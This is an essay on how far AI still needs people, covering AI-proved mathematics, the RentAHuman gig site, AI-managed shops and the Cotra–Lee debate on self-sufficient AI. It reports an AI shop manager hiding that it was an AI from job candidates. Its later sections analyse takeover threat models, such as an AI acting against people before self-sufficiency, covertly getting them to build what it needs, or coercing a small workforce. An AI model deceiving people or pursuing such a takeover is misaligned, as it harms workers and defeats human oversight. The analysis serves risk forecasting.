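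How useful a mathematician's ideas are depends on the price of testing them. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's results took $100 to $1,000 of computing. About one problem in eleven yielded a result, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per result was about $1,100 to $11,000. Suppose it costs $200 to test a mathematician's idea. If one idea in 50 works, each extra theorem costs $10,000, which is near the top of that range. If one in 500 works, it costs $100,000, and the money would be better spent on giving the AI more problems. These figures leave out the mathematician's pay. As AI gets better at finding proofs, the share of human ideas that it would have missed should shrink, which would bring supremacy even if human ideas never did harm.

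### Does the proof need it, or the reader?

An AI that did not care about people would have a use for only some of the work described so far. It would want valid proofs, which a computer can check. It would also want to know that it had proved the right theorem. If it needed Yang–Mills theory to predict how particles behave, a badly chosen definition would mislead it as much as anyone. The committee's stronger tests checked for this kind of mistake. But the committee also had to compare the theorem with what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, and an AI with its own purposes could decide for itself what to mean by the term.

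Simplifying a proof makes it easier to read and to build on. Alman and Vassilevska Williams got new results from their simplified argument. An AI might also value a proof that is easier to build on, though it would presumably prefer a version that was simple for itself, which could look nothing like one that is simple for people. It would have no use for an explanation written for human readers, and it would use credit only to find useful methods.

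A superintelligence may not even want most of the theorems. Wilton writes of open problems that "the value they have is the value we have given them." In *What's not new*, Shalit (2026), a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, says that even some of the most celebrated results in pure mathematics matter only to a handful of other mathematicians. In *Mathslopapocalypse*, Grossman (2026) recalls a specialist saying that perhaps 20 or 30 people in the world could understand her work. Many of the new algorithms have little practical use either. One of Google's six papers gives a method for factoring large numbers with a better theoretical guarantee than before, but on real computers it is no faster than the method already in use.

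The AI companies worked on these problems because people cared about the answers. So people matter to mathematics in 2026 partly as workers and partly as its audience. Their value as workers depends on how good the AI is, but they keep their value as an audience as long as whoever runs the AI cares what people want to know.

### What mathematicians expect to have left

Williams thinks the end goal "must always be human understanding". On that view, much of the work remains if nobody understands a theorem. He still finds it sad that the ability to solve problems no longer sets mathematicians apart. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, also faults current AI proofs for lacking understanding, and calls those from big technology companies "toxic waste", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Research*. Yet he predicts an era of "Big Math", in which teams of people and AI map thousands of problems at once.

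Moshkovitz can imagine a mathematical world that is "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas" for AI to check and carry out. Sauer warns against retreating to whatever currently looks like a human quality in mathematics, because that would force people into a shrinking role. He wants a much broader idea of what a mathematician does. His warning fits what happened in chess, where the human partner's special contributions disappeared one after another.

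Others doubt that anyone will pay mathematicians for the work AI leaves them. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, Hampshire (2026), an aspiring mathematician, replies to colleagues who said in July that people would still appraise, present and enjoy the new proofs. He says mathematicians are paid to prove theorems, and that their other duties had "better result in some damn good theorems". He expects at most a few of the old guard to keep their jobs. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), the head of the French Mathematical Society, compares using AI to doping, but says the profession had already joined a frantic race to publish without asking what its work was for.

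djbinder compares the shock to what professional Go players went through when AI overtook them. The players could go on competing with each other, as chess players do, however strong the machines became. Mathematics is cumulative, and a theorem stays proved. A person can prove it again for pleasure, but the field gains nothing new unless the second proof teaches people something.

Henry Bradford worries most that bright young people will no longer have enough reason to spend years learning to contribute to mathematics. This would affect the remaining human work too. The people who noticed that OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem was too weak had built their expertise during decades when universities paid people to prove theorems. If universities stop doing so, fewer people will be able to tell whether an AI has proved what it was supposed to prove.

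## AI agents that hire people

AI needs less and less help with mathematics, but software without a body can't carry a box across the street. In 2026, some AI agents (programs that carry out tasks using tools like email and web browsers) began paying people to do physical work. The best-known website for this is RentAHuman, which Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched on February 1 after building it in a day and a half. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that about 146,000 people had offered their services within days. Liteplo said that bots "need us".

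### From search to payment

A developer first connects the agent to the site through an interface built for software. The agent can then search people's profiles by skill, location and hourly rate. It either messages one person or posts an advertisement, which the site calls a bounty, and picks an applicant. The site holds the money while the person works. The person uploads proof, usually a photo stamped with the time or place, and the agent compares it with the task. When the agent approves the work, the site pays the worker and keeps a cut.

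Semafor describes an agent helping to run a convention that paid someone to deliver more beer when supplies ran low. Other advertisements offered $30 an hour for counting pigeons in Washington, $75 an hour for delivering cannabis gummies and $100 an hour for playing exhibition badminton. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) also describes jobs checking whether a shop's address exists, and finding and watering a tree that looks thirsty.

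### 539,000 workers and 303 advertisements

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every job advertisement visible on the site on February 20 and found 303. Together these had room for 12,049 workers, exactly the figure given on the home page. One advertisement could have 500 places, at $1 each, for people willing to follow a social media account. Semafor's report that the site had more than 11,000 job advertisements by mid-February almost certainly counts places for workers.

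The site had 539,000 registered workers by then, or about 45 for every place. The median pay was $25 per worker, and over a third of the advertisements offered less than $10. Mehta and Deshkumar report that 0.8% of places were filled, although their count of 295 filled places would make it 2.4%. Of the 37 advertisements marked as completed, 35 had no recorded worker.

In March, Tani gave Becher a much higher figure of about 5,500 completed jobs. It may include jobs for which agents booked people directly, without advertising. Even so, that is one job for every 107 people who had signed up.

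Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, spent two days trying to get work on RentAHuman and earned nothing. Ars Technica published his account as *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), and The Decoder summarised it in *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. No agent contacted him, even though he asked for only $5 an hour. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and tweeting about it, and got no reply. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He then took a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each, but the contact changed the meeting point while he was in a taxi, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. Every task turned out to be advertising for AI start-ups.

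One of the two researchers had a similar experience. He did an advertised task, which was to follow an Instagram page, and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted his application or paid him.

RentAHuman still exists in late 2026, but its growth has nearly stopped. Becher reported 590,000 workers in March, JURIST reported 776,000 in July, and the site's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, listed 787,000 in early December. The site now also offers to put a customer's sign on a busy street corner, test apps and collect data about people. Rivals have done worse. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found four job postings on one competing site in August and none on another.

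The company has three people, according to *RentAHuman*, a profile published by Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backs it. In the profile, Liteplo says the company reached $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. Recurring revenue normally means subscriptions, and Becher mentions a $9.99 monthly fee for workers who want a verified account. About 2,000 of those subscriptions would bring in $20,000. If the revenue came from these fees, people looking for work were a steadier source of income for the site than AI agents were.

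The profile also mentions an AI-managed laundromat, one of several live deployments meant to show how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures, but it gives no results.

### Agents, and people using agents

People posted most of the advertisements. In the February data, 67% came through the ordinary website and 33% through software interfaces. This split doesn't exactly separate people from agents, since a person can use a software interface and an agent can operate a browser. But some of the advertisements posted through software interfaces do look automated. One account, which went by "Claude" among other names, posted 20 advertisements, typically 28 seconds apart.

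For a later snapshot, from May 31, YeckehZaare used the site's own labels, which named an agent or bot as the employer in 72 of 779 advertisements. These labels are doubtful too, because in February the site had labelled nearly every advertisement "human", including all those that came through the interface for agents. Still, both measures put agents in the minority, even though the site promotes itself as a place where agents hire people.

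75% of the agents' advertisements asked for physical action, compared with 45% of those labelled human, as we would expect if agents mostly hire people because they have bodies. But the agents' 72 advertisements came from only 20 displayed names, and 30 of the advertisements were for research fieldwork, so a few users could account for the difference.

Even an agent that handles the whole hire may only be carrying out a person's wishes. Adi was advertising somebody's start-up, and Becher writes that Rogers found human founders micromanaging supposedly autonomous bots. The beer order is a better example of an agent hiring for itself, since the agent noticed the shortage while doing a larger job. Mehta and Deshkumar found a few cases that may be similar. A coding assistant posted seven software and design tasks, possibly without its user knowing. An agent called Bubo Dangerson explained, "I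 need a body," in an offer of $90 for the design of a robot shell, which drew 31 applicants.

### Shops with AI managers

Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, has put AI agents in charge of whole businesses. In 2025 it supplied the equipment for a vending machine that an Anthropic model managed. The business went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked the model into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

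The next experiment was a real shop, Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026. The company signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It watches the shop through security cameras.

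Luna also advertised for staff, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two full-time workers. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, it didn't tell some candidates that it was an AI when it thought this would make them less likely to take the job. The workers greet customers and restock the shelves, but they aren't allowed to sell things on their own. When a reporter for SFGate wanted a soda called Olipop, the clerk had him order it from Luna by telephone, and Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. Luna keeps mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking a worker to remove it. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he almost felt he was running the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist."

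In August, Andon Labs reviewed and carried out Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had forgotten it. It recommended dismissal only after people at the company told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

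Luna had predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After five months, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same April with Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating and hired baristas. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Some days it ordered too much bread, and other days it ordered bread too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove.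 Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff said they would probably explode.

By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000, partly on setup. It was doing no better six months later. Tuutti (2026) writes in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that most days bring fewer than ten purchases, and that on many days the AI alone costs at least as much as the café takes in.

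These businesses haven't reached adequacy on Cotra's scale. Andon Market would sell nothing without its clerks, but a clerk could sell the soda without Luna, and the shop would save the cost of the AI. For now, Luna costs more to run than its work is worth. That could change quickly, since Sonnet 4.6 is much weaker than the models that proved the theorems of 2026, and a better model might avoid mistakes such as forgetting its own attendance policy.

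An AI agent can also need people without gaining from employing them. Luna can't pursue its goal without staff, but it hasn't made a profit with them.

### What an AI employer buys

The jobs on RentAHuman and in the shops come down to a few things that software lacks.

| What the employer buys | Example | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| A body | Delivering beer, restocking shelves | Robots that do it for less |
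| A location | A glacier photo with GPS data, for $10 | Cameras or robots already there |
| Legal standing | Signing a lease | A change in the law, or an AI that ignores it |
| Human senses | Describing the taste of an egg roll | Sensors, unless the buyer wants to know what people like |
| Recordings of movement | Filming household chores | Enough recordings |

Better robots wouldn't give an AI legal standing. As JURIST points out, an agent has no legal identity, so a contract it makes must belong to someone else, perhaps its developer or the owner of the account. For example, Andon Labs signed Luna's lease and is the legal employer of its staff. Some posters on RentAHuman wanted a person's identity for worse purposes, offering $12 to $15 for each new Gmail account, $150 for a verified account on a financial platform, and $60 an hour for a software engineer to attend job interviews under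 someone else's profile.

This need exists because people wrote laws that recognise only people and their organisations. If those laws stayed in force, it could outlast the need for every other job in the table, but a takeover could end it immediately.

When AI agents hire people for their senses, they are partly buying opinions. Sensors may eventually describe an egg roll better than any person can, but RentAHuman also sells comparisons in which people choose between designs, and the buyer of a comparison wants to know what people prefer. Those opinions are valuable as long as someone wants to please people, which is also why people matter as an audience for mathematics.

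### Work that helps to end itself

Robots can't learn hand movements from text, so robotics companies pay people to record theirs. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) describes a staffing app, usually known for supplying line cooks, that pays people to do chores while wearing a camera. RentAHuman says it has handled such recordings too.

Other people control robots from a distance. Tau Robotics rents out humanoid robots to clean homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour. The robots can vacuum floors, wipe kitchen counters and take out the trash (Broderick, 2026, *A startup in California is renting out humanoid robots*). Staff bring the robot to the customer's home, and a trained operator at the company's facility steers it while AI helps with balance and motor control (Mugglehead, *Remote-controlled humanoid robots start cleaning homes in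 San Francisco*). The visits also help train the robots. The $30 has to cover the operator's pay, the delivery and the machine, so Tau is probably accepting a low price partly to get the data.

There is little public data on this work. The $30 is what a customer pays, which is a poor guide to an operator's wage, and there are no reliable figures for how many people record their chores or what they earn.

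Most work, such as washing dishes, has to be done again and again, but a company can use one recording of it to train any number of robots. Suppose that a million hours of recordings, paid at $20 an hour, were enough to teach robots to clean kitchens. The people who made the recordings would earn $20 million in total. If the robots then replaced 100,000 cleaners who each worked 1,500 hours a year at the same rate, the cleaners would lose $3 billion a year in wages, 150 times the total paid for the recordings.

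The real number of hours could be far higher, and robots may need new recordings for each new kind of task, so this work could last for years. But the companies buy it hoping to need less of it eventually.

### The owner and the robot

Every agent described here has a human owner who either supplies the money or has let the agent spend it, so the hiring may not show how much use the AI itself has for people. Most of the jobs Rogers was offered were publicity work, which is useful only to someone who wants people's attention. One of RentAHuman's best-known jobs was to stand in public with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. An AI pursuing its own goals would have little reason to pay for such work. Luna's staff have secure pay because Andon Labs guarantees it, and the company keeps the loss-making shop open to see how an AI runs one.

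RentAHuman's founders expect AI to create "demand for more human work, not less." So far, their site is evidence that software without a body has some use for people, but very few of those who signed up have found work through it. We can't infer from this what an AI with good robots would do.

Laundry illustrates how that choice might go. NBC Palm Springs' *Clothes-folding robot joins San Francisco laundry service, boosting business and curiosity* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a San Francisco laundry was using a robot called Isaac to fold clothes alongside its staff. Isaac folded about 30 items an hour, or one every two minutes. Suppose a person costs $24 an hour and folds 240 items in that time, which is ten cents an item. An AI manager choosing on cost alone would then pick Isaac only if the robot cost less than $3 an hour to run. A later model that folded an item in 30 seconds would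 be cheaper than the person at anything below $12 an hour.

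## How many people it takes to keep AI running

For much of the work that keeps AI running, no robot can yet do the whole job. Operators therefore can't choose between a robot and a worker by comparing costs, as a laundry can when either could fold the clothes. If every person died tomorrow, the power stations would stop before long, and the AIs would shut down for lack of electricity.

Self-sufficient AI would keep running without people. Cotra's definition, published in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, includes the chips, power supply, factories and robots that the AIs rely on, so knowing how to do the work isn't enough. An AI with the skill to run a power station still depends on people if it has no robots there. The AI population must also be able to keep growing. More efficient code could let the AIs fit more copies onto the same chips for a while, but eventually they would need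 more chips.

### From the power station to the quartz mine

People do some of the work at every stage of AI production, but losing them would cause problems much sooner at some stages than at others.

| Stage | What people do | If they all left |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Run, refuel and repair power stations and lines | Most chips would probably lose power within days or weeks |
| Data centres | Replace failed parts and maintain the cooling | Computing power would shrink as parts failed |
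| Chip factories | Adjust and repair the machines | Existing chips would work, but no new ones would follow |
| Chip-making machinery | Build and service it | Factories could run until a vital part wore out |
| Mines | Extract and purify quartz and metals | Industry would use up its stocks |
| Transport | Load, unload and repair vehicles, and drive most of them | Every other stage would run short |

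In Cotra's outline of chipmaking, specialised mines supply very pure quartz, factories turn it into silicon wafers, and lithography machines use light to print circuits on the wafers. In 2026 she debated how soon machines could do all this with Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI, who has long written about robots and self-driving cars. Lee guesses in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee) that machines already do most of the routine work inside chip factories. People stay because the machines sometimes need fixing, and someone has to be there on the night shift.

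The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, pointed out that it is hard to separate AI production from the rest of the economy. A mine needs trucks, the trucks need tyres, and the tyre factory needs its own suppliers, who may have little reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve most of this problem. Language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time from very broad training, and she thinks robots will learn physical skills in a similar way.

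She guessed that AI at its current scale needs tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. No one has done a proper count yet, so she would like someone to map the whole chain, count the people, machines and power plants it needs, and track the numbers from year to year.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years and a 10% or 20% chance of never happening.

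Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world have usually taken longer than people expected. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects the reason is repairs and thin profits. Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of cases a decade ago, but predicting how long the rest would take proved very hard.

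Cotra expects AI companies and their suppliers to move faster. They face less regulation than businesses that serve the public, they like new technology, and AI companies can buy or build any part of the chain that lags behind, with more money than lunch delivery ever attracted. She doubts that such obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years once the machines were capable enough.

Much of the disagreement is about robot bodies. Lee calls the human hand miraculous because it has a huge number of touch sensors, can move in many ways and can pick something up without crushing it. Robots can dance, which mostly relies on known physics, but they are bad at handling objects. Collier mentioned roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that today's sensors can't record the signals a robot would need to learn human dexterity. But robots might be able to use different senses, as self-driving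 cars use radar and lasers to make up for weaker cameras.

Cotra thinks robots are probably limited more by their AI than by their hands. If so, better AI would make existing robots much more useful. Lee partly conceded this, saying that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people fitted machines with bigger knobs. Epoch AI's *how fast could robot production scale up* says that most humanoid robots can't currently do much useful work, and that most buyers want them for research or marketing. This doesn't show whether the robots' bodies or their AI is the main limit.

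Durability may be the harder problem. People can work for decades, and their cuts heal. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week to replace a worn-out elbow motor. How much this matters depends on how many robots the AI needs. With 20 million, it would have to find the metal for about a billion motors a year, then make and fit them. With a thousand, it would need only 52,000 motors a year, and Lee accepts that an AI could cope with weekly breakdowns on that scale.

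Lee expects companies to keep choosing cheap, specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of the work, and to pay people to do the rest, such as carrying the parts over, clearing a jam or unloading the truck. If 20 million people keep AI running today and machines take over 99% of every job, the remaining work would fill the time of 200,000 people. But that work would come in short bursts at mines, telephone poles and substations all over the world, so more people might be needed to cover it. If 100,000 sites each needed someone on hand day and night, which takes about five employees per site, the total would be 500,000. If the industry then grew tenfold by adding similar sites, it would need 5 million.

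A general-purpose robot at each of those places would remove the need for people. Lee agrees, and considers humanoid robots the main thing to watch. If robotics advances quickly but factories ship few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people are still essential. Cotra would watch for any kind of automation spreading along the chain.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Lee also doubts that the AIs would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things that no textbook contains, such as how to set a particular machine to avoid a particular fault.

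Cotra has two replies. Companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on this knowledge, so the AIs may already have it by the time they need it. The AIs may also become such good learners that they can work it out again by trial and error, even if they do the job badly at first.

Lee wasn't sure that the commercial reasons for automating were so good. Replacing a few thousand workers saves their salaries, but it may not make a factory run much faster. Cotra answered that AI companies want many more factories than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of their chips, is building. Lee then suggested that the difficulty of passing on unwritten knowledge might be holding back new factories, especially in America. If he is right, whoever taught that knowledge to an AI could open factories wherever they liked, which would make automating more profitable. Unwritten knowledge would then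 make automation hard, but it would also strengthen Cotra's case that companies will try.

The AIs wouldn't have to restart the factories immediately. Suppose a tenth of all working chips failed each year. After five years without new ones, 59% would still work, and after twenty years 12%. An AI that kept the electricity on and could relearn chipmaking in five years would lose a lot of computing power but survive, though it probably wouldn't survive if relearning took several decades.

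Lee also thinks robots may need a completely different technology from steel and plastic to match the human body. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can land on a branch. Cotra replied that self-sufficient AI might arrive without good humanoid robots. She can imagine a superintelligence in a data centre directing people and robots in biology laboratories to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She thinks AIs might eventually run inside something like bacteria, made of common elements and able to replicate within hours. Lee says this could require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop, but he doesn't say it is impossible.

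Lee has the better evidence about how long robots have taken in the past, but people did nearly all the engineering in his examples. His fifty-year estimate assumes that AI won't speed up that engineering much, and evidence since the debate has weakened that assumption.

### The six milestones

In *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026), published in April, Cotra applied adequacy, parity and supremacy to AI research and AI production. She expected research to pass all three first, and described the timing like this:

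| Milestone | Cotra's expectation in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI research adequacy | Very close, and likely within a couple of years |
| AI research parity | Perhaps a couple of years later |
| AI research supremacy | Within another year |
| AI production adequacy, then parity and supremacy | Afterwards, mainly a matter of rolling out AI and making enough robots or other machines for it to operate |

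*AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of forecasts from the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts her date for research parity in early 2030. Redwood's own median was early 2031 for research parity, and late 2034 for parity in the AI supply chain and armed conflict together.

Production adequacy should come a little before self-sufficiency. If machines working alone make 100 chips a day while 1,000 fail, they have reached production adequacy, but the AI population is still shrinking. Cotra's ten-year forecast for self-sufficient AI therefore implies that she thought production adequacy was more likely than not by early 2036.

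She has since had reason to expect at least the research milestones sooner. In January she predicted that by December the best AI would succeed at about half of the software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. In February a new Claude model already succeeded at about half of the 12-hour tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, she raised her December forecast to over 100 hours.

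Much stronger evidence came in November. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an investigation by Cotra's colleagues at METR, who found that Anthropic's AI had improved about twice as fast in the year to October as in the year before. They thought AI was probably the main reason for the continued speed. Research also depends on computing power for experiments, and ideas get harder to find, so doubling the overall rate of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. Cotra estimates, very uncertainly, that the researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. If this acceleration causes further acceleration, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

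In response to the same findings, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones. That milestone is almost exactly parity in AI research, and the forecast places it about three years earlier than Cotra's April estimate. Others expect slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, although he also expects AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year.

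All the new evidence is about research. It suggests that an AI could design a better robot hand sooner, but someone would still have to manufacture it. In January Cotra gave self-sufficient AI a 2.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. According to Planned Obsolescence, the most likely route was for extremely capable AIs to reorganise industry around the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots in production, or around other machines already in use. Without such a reorganisation, the AIs would need far more robots, and going from 10,000 to 20 million takes eleven doublings.

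If the 2027 forecast is right about research and Lee is right about robots, AI will still need a great many people for decades after it becomes far better than they are at thinking.

### Cameras and earpieces

Cotra and Lee agree that during that time people might do physical jobs wearing a camera and an earpiece, while an AI watches and tells them what to do. Lee thinks that with willing workers, an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

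Suppose a technician is sent to repair a pump in a power station. The AI sees the pump through a camera, recognises the fault and tells the technician which valve to close and which bolt to loosen. If the technician reaches for the wrong one, the AI points it out. The AI supplies knowledge the technician would otherwise need training to have, while the technician contributes hands, balance and the stamina to work all day, which Lee thinks robots lack.

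Suppose a power station needs 50 technicians, and only 80 people in the region have the training. If 31 of them refuse to work, the station is short of staff. But if an AI can guide untrained workers through earpieces, almost anyone with steady hands could replace them. The station still needs 50 people, so workers can lose most of their bargaining power long before the AI needs fewer of them.

Skilled workers wouldn't lose all their usefulness, because some skills take physical practice. An AI can tell a beginner how to weld, but the first welds will still be bad. The cameras that let the AI guide workers would also record their work, and those recordings could help train robots to replace them. Recordings of household chores are already used to train robots.

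Lee and Cotra disagree about how few people could keep an AI system running. Cotra proposed a thousand people doing unskilled work, and later explained that she meant thousands of people working alongside millions of robots, much as a nearly automated factory still has someone who picks things up and puts them down. Lee admits he doesn't know the number, but he thinks it would take tens of millions because the work has to be done in so many places. If the AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine, and other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables.

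Cotra and Lee could both be right, because they assume different levels of automation. Cotra's figure assumes that robots can already do nearly everything on site, while Lee describes a world where they still leave 1% of the work at every site to people.

### Why a thousand is so different from ten million

An AI that needs 20 million workers also needs the people who support them. If each worker depends on four others, counting family, farmers, nurses and teachers, the AI has to sustain a society of 100 million. Those people have to cooperate with each other, and enough of them have to be willing to work for the AI. A general strike, or a government order to shut down the power stations, would seriously threaten the AI.

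A thousand workers are much easier to provide for. Paying each a million dollars a year would cost a billion dollars a year. Ten years of dry food for them would weigh around 2,400 tonnes and fit in one small cargo ship. The AI could assign a copy of itself to watch each worker all day. Cotra thinks that whether an AI needs a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000 people matters a lot for judging the risk of takeover, because an AI that needs only hundreds or thousands could rely on a few willing defectors or on people it had coerced.

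A small workforce has some power because each person matters more. If only a thousand people can keep the chip factories running, twenty saboteurs among them could do a lot of damage. In the account of when an AI would keep a worker, this means that R, the risk the person poses, is large. The AI could reduce R by keeping spare workers, which the earpieces make easy.

### What being needed protects

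An AI that needs people to keep running has a strong reason not to kill them all. Cotra uses AI self-sufficiency as a forecasting target partly because AIs that wiped out humanity before reaching it would be "taking themselves down with us."

Two papers from November 2026 examine how far AI's need for people protects humans from it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model families of AI systems that compete to spread. The systems sometimes crash, and people help restore them. In the model, if the AIs can't restore themselves, fewer of them recover from crashes as the human population shrinks. That leaves fewer AIs to harm people, and the human population never falls to zero.

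But in the model, helpful AIs spread only if people choose to restore those that helped them and can distinguish them well enough from those that didn't. Depending on people isn't enough to make AIs helpful, because helping takes resources that an AI could have used to spread, and when it makes people richer or more numerous, its unhelpful competitors benefit too. Choosing carefully takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit, so people are tempted to leave it to others. The incentive to help also disappears if the AIs become good enough at restoring themselves.

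Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether people who are useful to an AI would live better than they did before AI existed. In his model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI works at full productivity only if people get enough to sustain their labour and institutions. Without them, its productivity falls to a fraction θ. If it takes everything and loses the people, it produces θ times its maximum. If it gives them a share x and keeps them working, it produces 1 − x times its maximum. An AI that cares nothing for people, and that they can't hurt, will therefore give up a share only if

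x < 1 − θ.

Suppose AI makes resources in human hands four times as productive, so that people need a quarter of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. Suppose also that they need a tenth of all resources to keep working.

| AI's productivity without people (θ) | Most it would give up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | A deal can leave people better off than before AI |
| 80% | 20% | People keep working but are worse off than before AI |
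| 95% | 5% | The AI does better without them |

In the middle row, the AI keeps people because it would lose up to a fifth of its output without them, but no deal it would accept gives them as good a life as they had before. People may be worse off even in the top row. A deal exists that gives them more than a quarter, but what they get depends on their bargaining power. In Mohseni's model, a side can count only on what it would have if the talks failed. For people, this may be less than they had before AI, because a conflict could cost them land and energy. They might reasonably accept a bad deal to avoid a conflict that could leave them with even less.

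An AI could need people and still rule them, as Cotra suggested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress, with a potential takeover within six to twelve months. If a takeover came that soon, the AIs would almost certainly still need millions of workers. Those workers would have a good chance of surviving for a while, but the AIs would largely decide how well they lived.

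An AI could also turn against people before it is self-sufficient. If it expects to be able to build its own chip factories within five years, and its existing chips will last that long, it might decide that waiting is more dangerous than acting, because people might shut it down or build a rival in the meantime. It could stretch its supplies by stockpiling parts and taking the electricity that homes and other industries use now. It could also get people to build what it lacks before they realise what it is for.

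The same reasoning gives people a motive to act early. Mohseni points out that a party growing in power can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms once it is stronger, so the party losing power may prefer to act while it can. People's threat to stop work is strongest while AI still needs tens of millions of them, many with skills it can't yet pass on through an earpiece.

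## The years between AI managers and robot workers

*The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines how fast physical production could grow once AI can do human work, and describes three stages. The first is AI-directed human labour, in which people take instructions through an earpiece. The second is fully autonomous robot factories, where robots do all the physical work, including building more robots and factories. Production could then grow extremely fast, which is the industrial explosion of the title. The third is nanotechnology, with machines so small that they might copy themselves within days or weeks.

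Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take over thinking work before physical work. Thinking work leaves documents and recordings that an AI can learn from, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. Thinking work also happens on a computer, where nothing slips or jams. And a company that has trained an AI can run millions of copies straight away, whereas someone who designed a perfect robot today would need years to build millions of them.

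While AI is better than people at thinking but not yet at physical tasks, manual work could become more valuable. Suppose a factory takes $50 million of planning and $50 million of manual work. If AI makes the planning almost free, the factory costs about half as much, and investors will want more factories. If they order three instead of one, they spend $150 million on manual work instead of $50 million. But the planners now need jobs too, and if many of them take manual ones, wages may not rise much. Forethought leaves open whether wages would rise, but adds that pay might become more equal, because AI direction makes workers more interchangeable.

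Building data centres already takes a lot of manual work. In the most demanding scenario of CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, the United States needs about 140,000 more skilled tradespeople by 2030 than it can currently supply.

### Ten times as much from human hands

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over the work. They multiply three rough guesses: workers become twice as productive, firms run three times as well, and twice as many people do manual work. The product is twelve, which they round to ten.

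The guess about workers comes from studies of people doing similar jobs. In one study, a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) equaled 20% of average output, so a worker three standard deviations above average would produce 1.6 times the average. Another study implies 1.9 times. But this assumes that output follows a bell curve, and in some jobs a few people may be far better than everyone else. In a footnote about robots, Davidson and Hadshar cite a study in which workers one, two and three standard deviations up produce 2, 7 and 25 times as much as the median worker. Using 25 instead of 2 would make the total 150.

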